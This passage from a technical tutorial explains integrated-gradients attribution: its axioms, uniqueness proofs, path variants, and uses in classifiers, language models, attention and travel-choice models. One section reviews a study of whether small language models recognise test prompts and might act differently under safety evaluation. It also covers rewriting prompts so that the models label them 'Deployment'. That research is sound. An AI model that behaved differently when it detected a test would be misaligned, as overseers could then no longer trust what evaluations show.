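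The difference arises because the Shapley value uses the target only at inputs where each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value. Integrated gradients doesn't use most of those inputs and instead uses the target's slopes along the line.

The mixed inputs make the Shapley value slow to compute. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! possible orders. Even one order takes 10,000 passes through the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. Mixed inputs may also look nothing like the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could distort the attributions. The faded images on a straight line may also differ from the training data.

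### The axioms

Nobody can check these shares against a known right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues considered tests that alter the top-ranked pixels, but a bad result could come from the unnatural image, the network or the attribution method. They couldn't find a test that separated these causes, so they started from axioms, properties that any good method should have. Besides completeness, they used the following:

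| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the target differs too, that feature's attribution is not zero. |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the target gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output on every input get the same attributions. |
| Linearity | The attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$. |
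| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the target, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. |

The slope at the input fails the sensitivity axiom, as the flat stretch of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ showed. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation avoid that problem by passing differences from a baseline back through the layers, but they violate implementation invariance. The chain rule combines the slopes of separate layers into the slope of the whole function, however the function is split into layers. Differences don't generally combine this way, so the result can depend on how the network computes its output. Training can reach the same function with different weights, and it would be odd for the explanation to change with them.

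Linearity allowed us to subtract B's attributions from A's to explain the log-odds between them. Symmetry requires, for example, that the two inputs to $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x_1 + x_2)$ get equal attributions if both go from 0 to 1.

Much of this theory comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, several participants demand amounts of a shared service, and a function gives the cost of meeting all the demands. In the solution Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, each participant pays a price per unit equal to the marginal cost, averaged as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. If we treat demands as features and cost as the target, this is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

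### The uniqueness claim and its repair

The 2017 paper argued for the straight line in two steps. It cited Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing to show that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It then offered a proof that only the straight line preserves symmetry. The paper acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, also satisfy the axioms, but both steps turned out to have other counterexamples.

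Lundstrom and colleagues found the error in the first step. Friedman's theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative. Once they are, the axioms also permit paths that double back.

In the three-option network, suppose the path goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, -5)$, then to $(5, -5)$, $(5, 1)$ and finally $(1, 1)$. The attributions of A's probability still add up to 0.372, but $x_2$ gets 0.394 and $x_1$ gets $-0.022$, even though raising $x_1$ never lowers A's probability. On this path, $x_1$ gains almost no attribution as it rises, because A's probability is close to zero there, and then loses attribution as it falls from 5 to 1.

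Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values toward their actual values never lowers the target. They prove that a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy if and only if it averages attributions over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Integrated gradients uses one such path, and the Shapley value averages over $n!$ of them.

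The second step fails because symmetry constrains only features that start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas pointed this out in 2021. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple counterexample:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Two features that travel the same distance have the same exponent and move at the same rate, so the path preserves symmetry. But on a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, $x_2$ has covered half its distance by $t = 1/16$, when $x_1$ has covered only a sixteenth of its own.

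Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the claim by requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can then rescale every feature that changes so that it runs from 0 to 1, which makes symmetry apply to every pair of them. If feature $i$ were ahead of feature $j$ on some stretch of the path, we could choose a target that equals $x_ix_j$ on that stretch and stays constant elsewhere. The slope for $i$ would be $x_j$, the smaller value, so $i$ would get less attribution than $j* even though swapping them leaves the target unchanged. The features must therefore move together, and undoing the rescaling gives the straight line from the baseline to the input.

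Their paper contains four sets of requirements that only integrated gradients satisfies:

| Requirements | Methods considered |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and independence from units | Single monotone paths |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, independence from units and proportionality | All baseline methods |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity | All baseline methods |
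| Dividing products of powers in proportion to the exponents, and continuity when polynomials approximate the target | All baseline methods, for smooth (analytic) targets |

The result in the first row leaves out the Shapley value only because it considers single paths, which take less computation than averages over many paths. The results in the other three rows rule it out through their extra requirements, so those requirements need to be examined more closely.

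Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the target depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients divides the total of 64 into 16 and 48, while the Shapley value divides it into 19 and 45. Proportional shares seem fair if the features are dollars that investors put into a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that they are less obviously right for a network.

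Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's, its attribution per unit of change is not greater either, even if the two features belong to different targets. For example, the slope of $x_1^3x_2/3$ in $x_1$ and the slope of $x_1^2x_2^2/2$ in $x_2$ are both $x_1^2x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives 1/4 to $x_1$ in the first function and 1/4 to $x_2$ in the second, but the Shapley value gives them 1/6 and 1/4. The requirement is persuasive if an attribution should depend only on a feature's own slopes, but that is close to assuming the gradient-based view from the start.

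Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is one best method. Researchers in cost sharing have proved that no method can satisfy every desirable property.

### What the axioms leave open

All these theorems take the target and the baseline as given. Integrated gradients satisfies the axioms for every target and baseline we have tried on the three-option network. Even implementation invariance depends on the target, because two networks can have the same probabilities on every input but different logits. The axioms also don't determine whether to use one baseline or many. Lundstrom and colleagues show that an average over baselines, as in Expected Gradients, satisfies corresponding versions of them.

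An attribution can also satisfy the axioms without being useful to the person reading it. Someone who wants to know which words to change in a prompt may learn more from trying the changes than from a fair division of the score among the words.

Finally, the theorems treat every point between the baseline and the input as an equally good place to measure a slope. This is hard to defend for text, where the point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token is not the embedding of any word. The network was not trained on such inputs, so its slope there may have little to do with how it handles real sentences.

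### Paths through nearby words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replace the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. For each word in the text, the method works as follows:

1. Find the word's nearest neighbors in the embedding space.
2. Pick one neighbor as the anchor. One rule takes the neighbor that needs the least adjustment in step 3, and another takes the one with the most components already between the word's value and the baseline's.
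3. Keep the anchor's components that lie between those two values, and move the others to a point slightly closer to the baseline than the current word. The adjusted anchor is the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has the chosen number of points, and connect it to the baseline.
5. Multiply the slope at each point by the step to the next point, and add up the results.

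Sanyal and Ren tested three language models trained to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, using three collections of reviews. One measure, comprehensiveness, was how much the predicted class's probability fell when the top-ranked fifth of the words was removed. For DistilBERT on the SST2 collection, it rose from 0.248 with integrated gradients to 0.310 with the better rule. The average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229. By their count, the new method did best in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. People who ranked highlighted sentences also preferred its explanations, but this shows only that the explanations looked convincing.

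It is less clear whether staying near related words caused the improvement. Sanyal and Ren also tried anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB reviews, masking the top words lowered the log-probability of DistilBERT's prediction by 0.446 with integrated gradients, 0.834 with random anchors and 0.878 with the best rule. Random anchors achieved about 90% of the best rule's gain over integrated gradients. Across the nine combinations, the correlation between the distance to real words and the test score ranged from $-0.68$ to 1.00.

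The method also makes the integral harder to compute. Unlike on a straight line, adding points makes the path longer, so the completeness gap grows. Sanyal and Ren address this by inserting midpoints between neighboring points. Doing this three times on SST2 reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but it also reduced the fall in log-probability from 1.259 to 1.181. In addition, the midpoints are blends of embeddings, which the method was meant to avoid.

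### One word at a time

A straight path also blends all the words at once, so the intermediate text may mean something quite different from the original. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, keeps every word but one at its actual embedding. The path for word $i$ starts from the text with only that word masked and ends at the full text. The method then repeats this for every other word and divides all the scores by a common factor. (Enguehard's abbreviation, SIG, also stands for Shapley Integrated Gradients, a different method.)

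Completeness holds for each word separately. Before the division, the attributions of the components of word $i$ add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the text with word $i$ masked. The right side needs no gradients, so running the model once on the full text and once with each word masked gives the same word scores without any integration error. For a sentence of 25 words, that takes 26 passes, compared with 1,250 gradients at 50 steps per word. The integral adds only a division among the components of each embedding, which analysts of text rarely need.

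The scores no longer add up to one overall change. In the three-option network, resetting one feature at a time gives 0.129 for $x_1$ and 0.237 for $x_2$, which total 0.366 instead of 0.372. The discrepancy is much larger for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, where each feature gets 1 although the output changes by only 1 in total. The scores can also fall well short of the change. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant" and either word is enough for a positive label, masking one changes little, so both get almost no attribution.

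Enguehard believes the method breaks symmetry too, but the example given doesn't show this. If a model treats two positions alike and both contain the same word, masking either one gives the same output, so their scores are equal.

Enguehard used the same three models and review collections as Sanyal and Ren, and ran every method with both a padding baseline and a mask baseline. These are the comprehensiveness scores on SST2, where higher is better:

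| Model | Baseline | Integrated Gradients | Discretized Integrated Gradients | Sequential Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Padding | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT | Mask | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| RoBERTa | Padding | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa | Mask | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| BERT | Padding | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.393 |
| BERT | Mask | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |

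With a padding baseline, the path through nearby words does better than the straight line on all three models, but with a mask baseline it does worse on all three. Changing the baseline improved the straight line's results far more than changing the path had, which undermines the idea that blended embeddings were the main problem.

Sequential Integrated Gradients has the highest score in every row, but the test favors it. The method scores a word by how much the prediction changes without that word, and the test removes the top-scoring words and measures how much the prediction changes.

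In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) again tried to route the path through words. Their method places equally spaced points on the straight line, looks for words near each point, and then chooses and adjusts an anchor as Sanyal and Ren do. This keeps the path close to the line. On SST2, comprehensiveness for DistilBERT was 0.389, compared with 0.301 for Discretized Integrated Gradients and 0.248 for the straight line.

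Much of this improvement probably comes from the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu used a mask baseline for their own method, but their SST2 results for the straight-line path are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline. Enguehard's straight-line path with a mask baseline scored 0.445 on DistilBERT and 0.345 on BERT, higher than the new method's 0.389 and 0.293.

The scores were much closer on question answering, where both methods ran on a BERT model. Comprehensiveness for the first word of the answer was 0.742 with the new method and 0.732 with the straight-line path.

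Both methods also fall short of completeness, with a median gap of 15% to 31% for the new method and 30% to 110% for Discretized Integrated Gradients, compared with the usual limit of 5%. The new method is also slower than either alternative because it searches for words near every point. If a model has a mask token, the straight line from a masked text is the better path to try first.

### Does the path help in newer language models?

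All of these experiments used models trained for a specific task. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, tested attributions for next-token prediction in six newer language models. They replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. One set of passages, LAMBADA, requires clues from several sentences to predict the last word, and the other contains German text with English translations. The table shows the size of the fall, so higher is better:

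| Model | LAMBADA, Integrated Gradients | LAMBADA, gradient times input | Translation, Integrated Gradients | Translation, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

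Gradient times input, which takes a single gradient at the actual text, did clearly better than integrated gradients in six of the twelve comparisons and about equally well in five. Integrated gradients did clearly better only on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Enguehard found the reverse, with gradient times input reaching a comprehensiveness of only 0.112 on DistilBERT.

Part of the gap may be integration error, because Liu and colleagues used only 20 points on the path. The type of model may also matter. A sentiment classifier is often nearly certain of its answer, which makes the slope at the input uninformative, while a model predicting the next token is often less certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best method could depend on the model's architecture.

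Their own method, Jacobian Scopes, also uses only local slopes. One version, Fisher Scope, finds the direction in the model's final layer that changes the whole predicted distribution fastest and measures how strongly each token can push the output in that direction. It needs one backward pass. It beat integrated gradients in eleven of the twelve comparisons, although some margins were small. Its scores have no sign and don't add up to a change in the output, so they show which tokens the prediction is sensitive to but not which ones favored an option.

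For a new language model, an analyst should therefore compare integrated gradients with gradient times input before committing to the extra computation a path requires. If the simpler method ranks tokens just as well, that computation is worthwhile only when the analyst needs attributions that sum to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline.

### Paths through probabilities

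Other researchers have changed the path for images. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the features with small gradients, to avoid regions where the gradients are noisy, as Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) describe in *FRInGe*. Blur Integrated Gradients gradually brings an image into focus instead of brightening it. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a separate generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic, so the explanation also depends on that model.

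Martino and Tschiatschek start from the choice probabilities instead of the input. The reference is the distribution that gives every option the same probability, as in Tan's maximum-entropy baseline. Their path follows the shortest route from the actual prediction to this reference, using a standard measure of distance between distributions called the Fisher–Rao distance. The square roots of a set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius one, because their squares add up to one. The shortest route is then an arc of a great circle:

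$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q}$$

Here $p$ is the prediction, $q$ is the uniform distribution and $\theta$ is the angle between their square roots. Squaring the components of $s(\alpha)$ gives the probabilities at position $\alpha$.

In the three-option network, the path starts at probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035 and reaches 0.532, 0.313 and 0.155 at its midpoint. Only the input $(0.351, 0.531)$ produces the midpoint probabilities, so the path bends away from the straight line before it ends at $(0, 0)$. With A's logit as the target, the attributions are still 2 and 1, because that logit contains no interactions.

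In an image classifier, many inputs can produce the same probabilities, and no formula finds them. The method therefore divides the path into short stages and repeatedly adjusts the image to bring its prediction closer to that of the next stage. It limits how much the prediction and the pixels can change at each step and discourages abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. It then adds up the slopes of the target logit along the series of images.

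Martino and Tschiatschek report that the method's clearest improvement on six ImageNet classifiers was on one measure, Magnitude Aligned Scoring. They describe the method as only competitive on the more familiar tests that add or remove pixels.

The path now depends on the network, whereas the paths in the uniqueness theorems depend only on the input and the baseline. Averaging two networks also changes the path, so the attributions are no longer linear across networks. For a single network, the full method uses the same path for every option, so we can still subtract option B's attributions from option A's. A faster version considers only the chosen option against all the others, so its path changes with the option and the subtraction no longer works.

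The search may also stop before the options are equally likely. The attributions then explain the difference from whatever image the search reached.

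## Applying the method to classifiers, language models and models of human choice

An analyst has to decide what a real network's options are before choosing a target, a baseline and a path. A classifier has a fixed list of options. A language model may choose between two words or between whole sentences, and its attention layers also choose among positions in the text. In a model of human choice, the options are things a person could do, such as driving or taking the bus.

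### A classifier of questions

Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions about tables by the type of answer they need, such as a number, a date, text, or yes/no. Programmers often do this with hand-written rules that look for trigger phrases. A question that starts with "when" probably asks for a date. The researchers hoped to find new trigger phrases by attributing the network's predictions to the words of each question, with a baseline of all-zero embeddings.

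Many of the attributions matched the usual rules, such as that "how many" signals a numeric answer. They also suggested a new rule, that "total number" signals one too. But the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, presumably because the name appeared mostly in such questions during training. It correctly classified "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" as a yes-or-no question, so measuring its accuracy on this question would not have revealed the problem.

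An attribution applies to one word in one question, so establishing a general rule takes further tests. One test is to replace "charles" with another first name and see whether the probability of yes or no falls. Another is to put "charles" into questions that ask for a date. Without such tests, the attribution is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it does not show how often the shortcut changes an answer.

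In the same paper, the researchers did follow up a suspicious pattern. They applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, using a baseline with all the atom and atom-pair features set to zero. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then inspected the network's design and found a flaw that explained the pattern. The network did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

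The signs of attributions can be harder to interpret. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the attributions fell on a few spots that seemed to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. But because the baseline was black, a negative attribution inside a lesion means that brightening those pixels from black to their actual values lowered the score, which would also happen if the network treated dark spots as a sign of disease. A baseline in the color of healthy tissue would help distinguish the two explanations.

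### A forced choice between two words

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* used the choice between "Evaluation" and "Deployment" to study whether language models can recognize a test. If they can, they might behave differently during a safety test than in ordinary use.

The researchers gave 300 texts to two small language models, Phi-3 Mini and the larger Phi-3 Medium. Some texts were bare test items, such as a probability question with four lettered answers. Others put the same task in a realistic setting, such as checking a new exercise for a tutoring app. The researchers computed attributions for the logit of "Evaluation" minus the logit of "Deployment" at the last position, which cancels anything that raises both equally. Tokens with positive attributions pushed the model toward "Evaluation". The baseline was all zeros, and the path had 50 steps.

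The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total signal in Phi-3 Mini, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. Multiple-choice markers and terse, formal phrasing were prominent among Phi-3 Mini's top tokens. The researchers conclude that the smaller model matches surface patterns while the larger one uses more of the context. The figures are consistent with this, but a model could also spread its attributions over many formatting tokens, so a low concentration is not in itself evidence that a model uses more of the context.

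The scores also leave out part of the change in the target. Each text came with instructions for the model, and the researchers set the attributions of those instructions to zero so that only the text would be scored. But their baseline had replaced the instructions with zeros too, so the instructions accounted for part of the change. Without their share, the remaining attributions no longer satisfy completeness.

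In the three-option network, let $x_2$ stand for the instructions and $x_1$ for the text, with A's probability as the target. With $(0, 0)$ as the baseline, deleting $x_2$'s attribution leaves 0.135 of the total 0.372. If the baseline is $(0, 1)$ instead, the instructions stay fixed and $x_1$ gets 0.129, which is exactly how much adding the text raises A's probability when the instructions are already there. Keeping the instructions in the baseline, as suggested earlier, therefore measures the intended effect and keeps the completeness check usable.

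The researchers then tested whether rewording the prompt would change the model's answer. They collected the tokens with the strongest attributions into a dictionary of phrases that promote or inhibit the answer "Evaluation". Another language model used the dictionary to rewrite 200 prompts that the models had confidently labeled as evaluations. The rewriting changed the answer to "Deployment" for 59.5% of prompts with Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% with Phi-3 Medium. With four other models, for which the researchers had not computed attributions, it changed the answer for 39.0% to 56.0% of prompts.

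This is only weak confirmation of the attributions, because the rewriting changed much more than the top-ranked tokens. The rewriting instructions also called for realistic names, a setting such as an email or a chat message, and the removal of all testing language. Those changes alone might have flipped many answers, and the study does not report a control in which the same model rewrote the prompts without the dictionary. A more direct test would delete the highest-ranked tokens from one copy of a prompt and an equal number of random tokens from another.

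Even with perfect confirmation, the attributions would explain only how a model labels a text when told to label it. A model that is solving the problem instead may use different cues or none at all.

### Answers of several tokens

"Evaluation" and "Deployment" are convenient options because a single token can separate them. In most multiple-choice tests, an option is a phrase or a sentence. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ABLE*, score such an option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

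$$S_c = \sum_j \log P(o_j \mid q, o_{<j})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_j$ is token $j$ of option $c$, and $o_{<j}$ is the tokens before it. The sum is the log-probability that the model writes the whole option. Applying a softmax to the sums gives a choice probability for each option. The sums therefore serve as logits, and the difference between two of them is the log-odds between two complete answers.

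*ABLE* compares language models by the parts of a question they depend on. It covers 239 models and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, and computes a separate set of attributions for each option. With so many models, the researchers used gradient times input, which takes less computation than integrated gradients, but the same target, the option's log-probability, works for both. With integrated gradients, the option's tokens should stay fixed along the path, so that the attributions add up to the amount by which the question raised the option's log-probability.

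Models split words into tokens in different ways, which makes their token scores hard to compare. Researchers have converted token scores into word scores by dividing each token's score equally among its characters and then adding up the characters' scores in each word. This procedure is also useful for integrated gradients. It preserves the total, so completeness still holds for the word scores.

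A summed target has two drawbacks. To see them, suppose the three-option network generates a two-token answer and its logits are the same at both tokens.

| Target | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of A | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Log-probability of B | 0.29 | −0.54 | −0.25 |
| Log-probability of the answer "A B" | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| "A" compared with "B B", summed | −0.29 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
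| "A" compared with "B B", averaged per token | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the answer "A B", feature $x_2$ made the first token more likely and the second less likely. The two effects nearly cancel in the sum, so $x_2$ seems to matter very little. Attributing each token separately would show both effects.

The last two rows show the effect of length. Feature $x_1$ raises the log-probabilities of A and B equally. The answer "A" gets this increase once and "B B" gets it twice, so $x_1$ counts against "A" when we sum the log-probabilities. If we divide each sum by the number of tokens, $x_1$ becomes irrelevant again. Each result is correct for its own score. The right target is the score that the system uses to choose its answer, so an analyst should find out whether that score is a sum or an average.

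Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a system that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". They attributed the probability of each German token to the English tokens, producing a grid that matches up the two sentences, with "und" attributed mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning". With log-probabilities instead, we could add up the rows of the grid to explain the whole German sentence. The grid requires a backward pass for each output token at every step of the path, whereas attributing the summed log-probability directly requires only one per step.

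### Long reasoning traces

Some language models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which makes a list of token scores too long to read. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, group the tokens into segments, starting a new one at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The target is the model's prediction of the correct answer, and the baseline is usually the embedding of the padding token. If the $N$ tokens of a segment have attributions $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the segment gets two scores:

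$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n a_n\right|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

Consistency is 1 if all the attributions have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely.

On mathematics problems, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength, in both correct and incorrect traces. The researchers then trained models only on segments with high strength and a consistency of at most 0.8. This improved accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened the output by up to 18% compared with training on the full traces.

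Neither score measures how far a segment moved the model toward the answer. For example, a segment with attributions of 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.2 has a strength of 0.55, while one with four attributions of 0.1 has a strength of 0.20. But the first segment raised the target by 0.1 and the second by 0.4. Strength still favors long segments, because it equals the average absolute attribution multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$.

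The researchers prefer mixed signs because they see them as a sign of reflection, in which the model considers a mistake and corrects it. That may be true of some segments, but mixed signs could also come from a flat part of the path, since the Split IG experiments on image classifiers found large opposing attributions where the target was hardly changing. A separate check provides better evidence. The researchers added the segments one at a time and had the model answer 32 times after each addition. The correct answer became more frequent after segments the method had marked as important than after the others.

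Integrated gradients also can't measure how an early segment of a reasoning trace influenced what the model wrote later in the trace. This limitation doesn't arise with a fixed question, because the model didn't write the question. An early segment can help by leading the model to write a useful equation, but integrated gradients treats the whole trace as given input and attributes the equation's effect to the equation. The researchers argue that the method captures indirect influence, but this is true only of influence that passes through the network's internal activity. To measure the early segment's influence on the later text, an analyst would have to change that segment and have the model write the rest again.

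### Answers that form gradually

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked answer and fills it in over many steps, so we can ask when a word in the prompt matters as well as how much. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) adapts integrated gradients to answer both questions for DiffuGPT-M, a 355-million-parameter model run for 64 steps.

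By default, the target at each step is the summed log-probability of the tokens that the model has filled in so far. This sum changes as the answer gets longer, so tasks in which the number of filled-in tokens grows use a length-normalized version. The baseline masks the prompt but keeps the filled-in tokens. The path runs between the activations that the original input and the baseline produce in a chosen layer, rather than between the inputs themselves. Repeating the calculation for different layers and steps gives a map of where and when the prompt matters.

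In one task, the model had to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was strongly biased toward "yes", getting 90.8% of the same-meaning pairs right but only 36.4% of the different-meaning pairs. Aswal and Hudelot tested whether "yes" and "no" answers depend on the prompt at different depths in the network. They found almost no difference, since the attributions for both answers were centered just above layer 7 of 24.

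In another task, the prompt listed made-up facts, such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus", and the model had to work out which of two categories a character belonged to. The target was the log-probability of the correct answer sentence minus that of the same sentence with the wrong category. Subtracting removes most of the effect of length and wording. The support for the correct category came mainly from the chain of facts that leads to it. This chain provided about the same share of the support on the 69 questions where the model chose the wrong category.

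Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the errors come from how the model uses the facts, not from relying on the wrong ones. The result does suggest that the model still used the right chain. But it only partly explains the errors, because a wrong answer means that the other category had more support, and the result shows only where the support for the correct category came from.

The attributions for inner layers are also harder to interpret than those for the input. Partway through the network, the activations at one word's position already contain information from other words, and some of the prompt's information has moved to the answer's positions. Completeness holds for all positions together, so the scores at the prompt's positions add up to only part of its effect, as they did when the Phi-3 researchers dropped the instructions. This may be why the prompt's attributions shrink in deeper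 layers in one of the published examples.

The number of points on the path also needs checking. The experiments used 12, but the published completeness test used between 200 and 1,000. Its errors were below 1% at 1,000 points, which shows that the code is correct but not that 12 points are enough. Aswal and Hudelot recommend the method as a first check that takes little compute, followed by experiments that change the network's activations directly.

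### Attention as a choice among positions

Each of a language model's many attention heads computes how much information a token takes from itself and from each earlier token. The head gives each of these positions a score and applies a softmax to the scores. The positions are therefore the options, the scores are the logits, and the attention weights are the choice probabilities.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use integrated gradients to explain why a head gives a high weight to a particular position. The scores are sums of contributions from the word embeddings and from components in earlier layers. Let $c_{ij}$ be the amount that contribution $i$ adds to the score of position $j$. The path multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, and $p_j(t)$ is the weight of position $j$ at that point.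 The attribution of contribution $i$ to the weight of position $s$ is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_{is} - \sum_j c_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

The expression inside the integral is the softmax slope from earlier, with attention weights in place of choice probabilities.

The three-option network has this form, with A, B and C as the positions. The input $x_1$ adds 2, 2 and 0 to their scores, and $x_2$ adds 1, 0 and 0. The formula gives the same attributions for A's weight as before, 0.135 to $x_1$ and 0.237 to $x_2$.

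The calculation needs no backward pass through the network because the slopes of the softmax are known. Franco and colleagues evaluated the integral numerically with 64 steps. The baseline sets all the scores to zero, which gives each of $d$ positions a weight of $1/d$, so the attributions add up to the actual weight minus $1/d$. They therefore explain why the weight differs from what it would be under equal attention, which may not be the most useful comparison for a head that nearly always favors a certain position.

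After computing the attributions, Franco and colleagues remove contributions from the highest-ranked down, recalculating the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold of between $1.5/d$ and $2.5/d$ (0.075 to 0.125 with $d = 20$ positions). The removals directly confirm that the selected contributions together kept the weight high. But the ranking stays fixed while the weights change, so removing fewer contributions might have been enough.

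Repeating this for earlier heads produces a circuit, a map of the components that led to an answer. On a task where Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, must name the recipient of something, the circuits averaged 87 components and 215 connections. An earlier method, which replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, produced 688 components and 7,086 connections. The new method also defines the contributions more narrowly, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from integrated gradients.

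An attention weight shows where a head takes information from, but not how that information affects the answer. Sundararajan and colleagues also warn against using attention in place of attribution, because an input can influence the output through routes other than attention. Using an attention weight as the target of attribution explains one internal choice, so explaining the choice of the next token requires a different target.

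### Neural models of human choice

Economists use the softmax to predict what people will choose. In their models, the logit of an option is its utility, meaning how attractive it is to the person. Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that the softmax gives the choice probabilities if people pick the option with the highest utility after a particular kind of random variation is added to each option's utility. Traditional models usually calculate utility as a weighted sum of variables such as cost and travel time, but a neural network can learn a more complicated formula from data.

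Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, trained such networks on a survey from Singapore. The data contained 8,418 choices among walking, public transit, ride-hailing, driving and using an autonomous vehicle, described by 25 variables. To interpret the networks, they computed the measures that economists take from traditional models. The probability derivative is the slope of an option's probability with respect to a variable. The elasticity rescales the slope into percentages:

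$$e_{ki} = \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{x_i}{p_k}$$

The elasticity of option $k$'s probability with respect to variable $x_i$ is the approximate percentage change in that probability when $x_i$ rises by 1%. It equals gradient times input with the option's log-probability as the target, so it is a local measure.

To compare elasticities with path attributions, suppose that A, B and C in the three-option network are rail, bus and car. Feature $x_1$ is a discount on both rail and bus, and $x_2$ is a faster rail service. Both policies are fully in place, and the baseline is the situation before either was introduced.

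| Option | Measure | $x_1$ (discount) | $x_2$ (faster rail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Slope now | 0.050 | 0.208 |
| Rail | Elasticity now | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Rail | Attribution since the baseline | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Car | Slope now | −0.068 | −0.025 |
| Car | Elasticity now | −1.93 | −0.71 |
| Car | Attribution since the baseline | −0.230 | −0.068 |

A planner considering a larger discount needs the slope or the elasticity. Raising the discount by 10% would increase rail's probability by only about 0.7%, or half a percentage point, because few people still drive. The same planner would need the attributions to report what the existing policies achieved. The discount accounts for more than a third of the rise in rail travel and over three quarters of the fall in driving.

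Using either measure for the other purpose would be misleading. The elasticity for rail makes the discount look almost useless, although it caused most of the drop in driving. The attributions could make a larger discount look like a good investment, although driving can fall by only another 3.5 percentage points. If only one policy has changed, the planner can just run the network with and without it.

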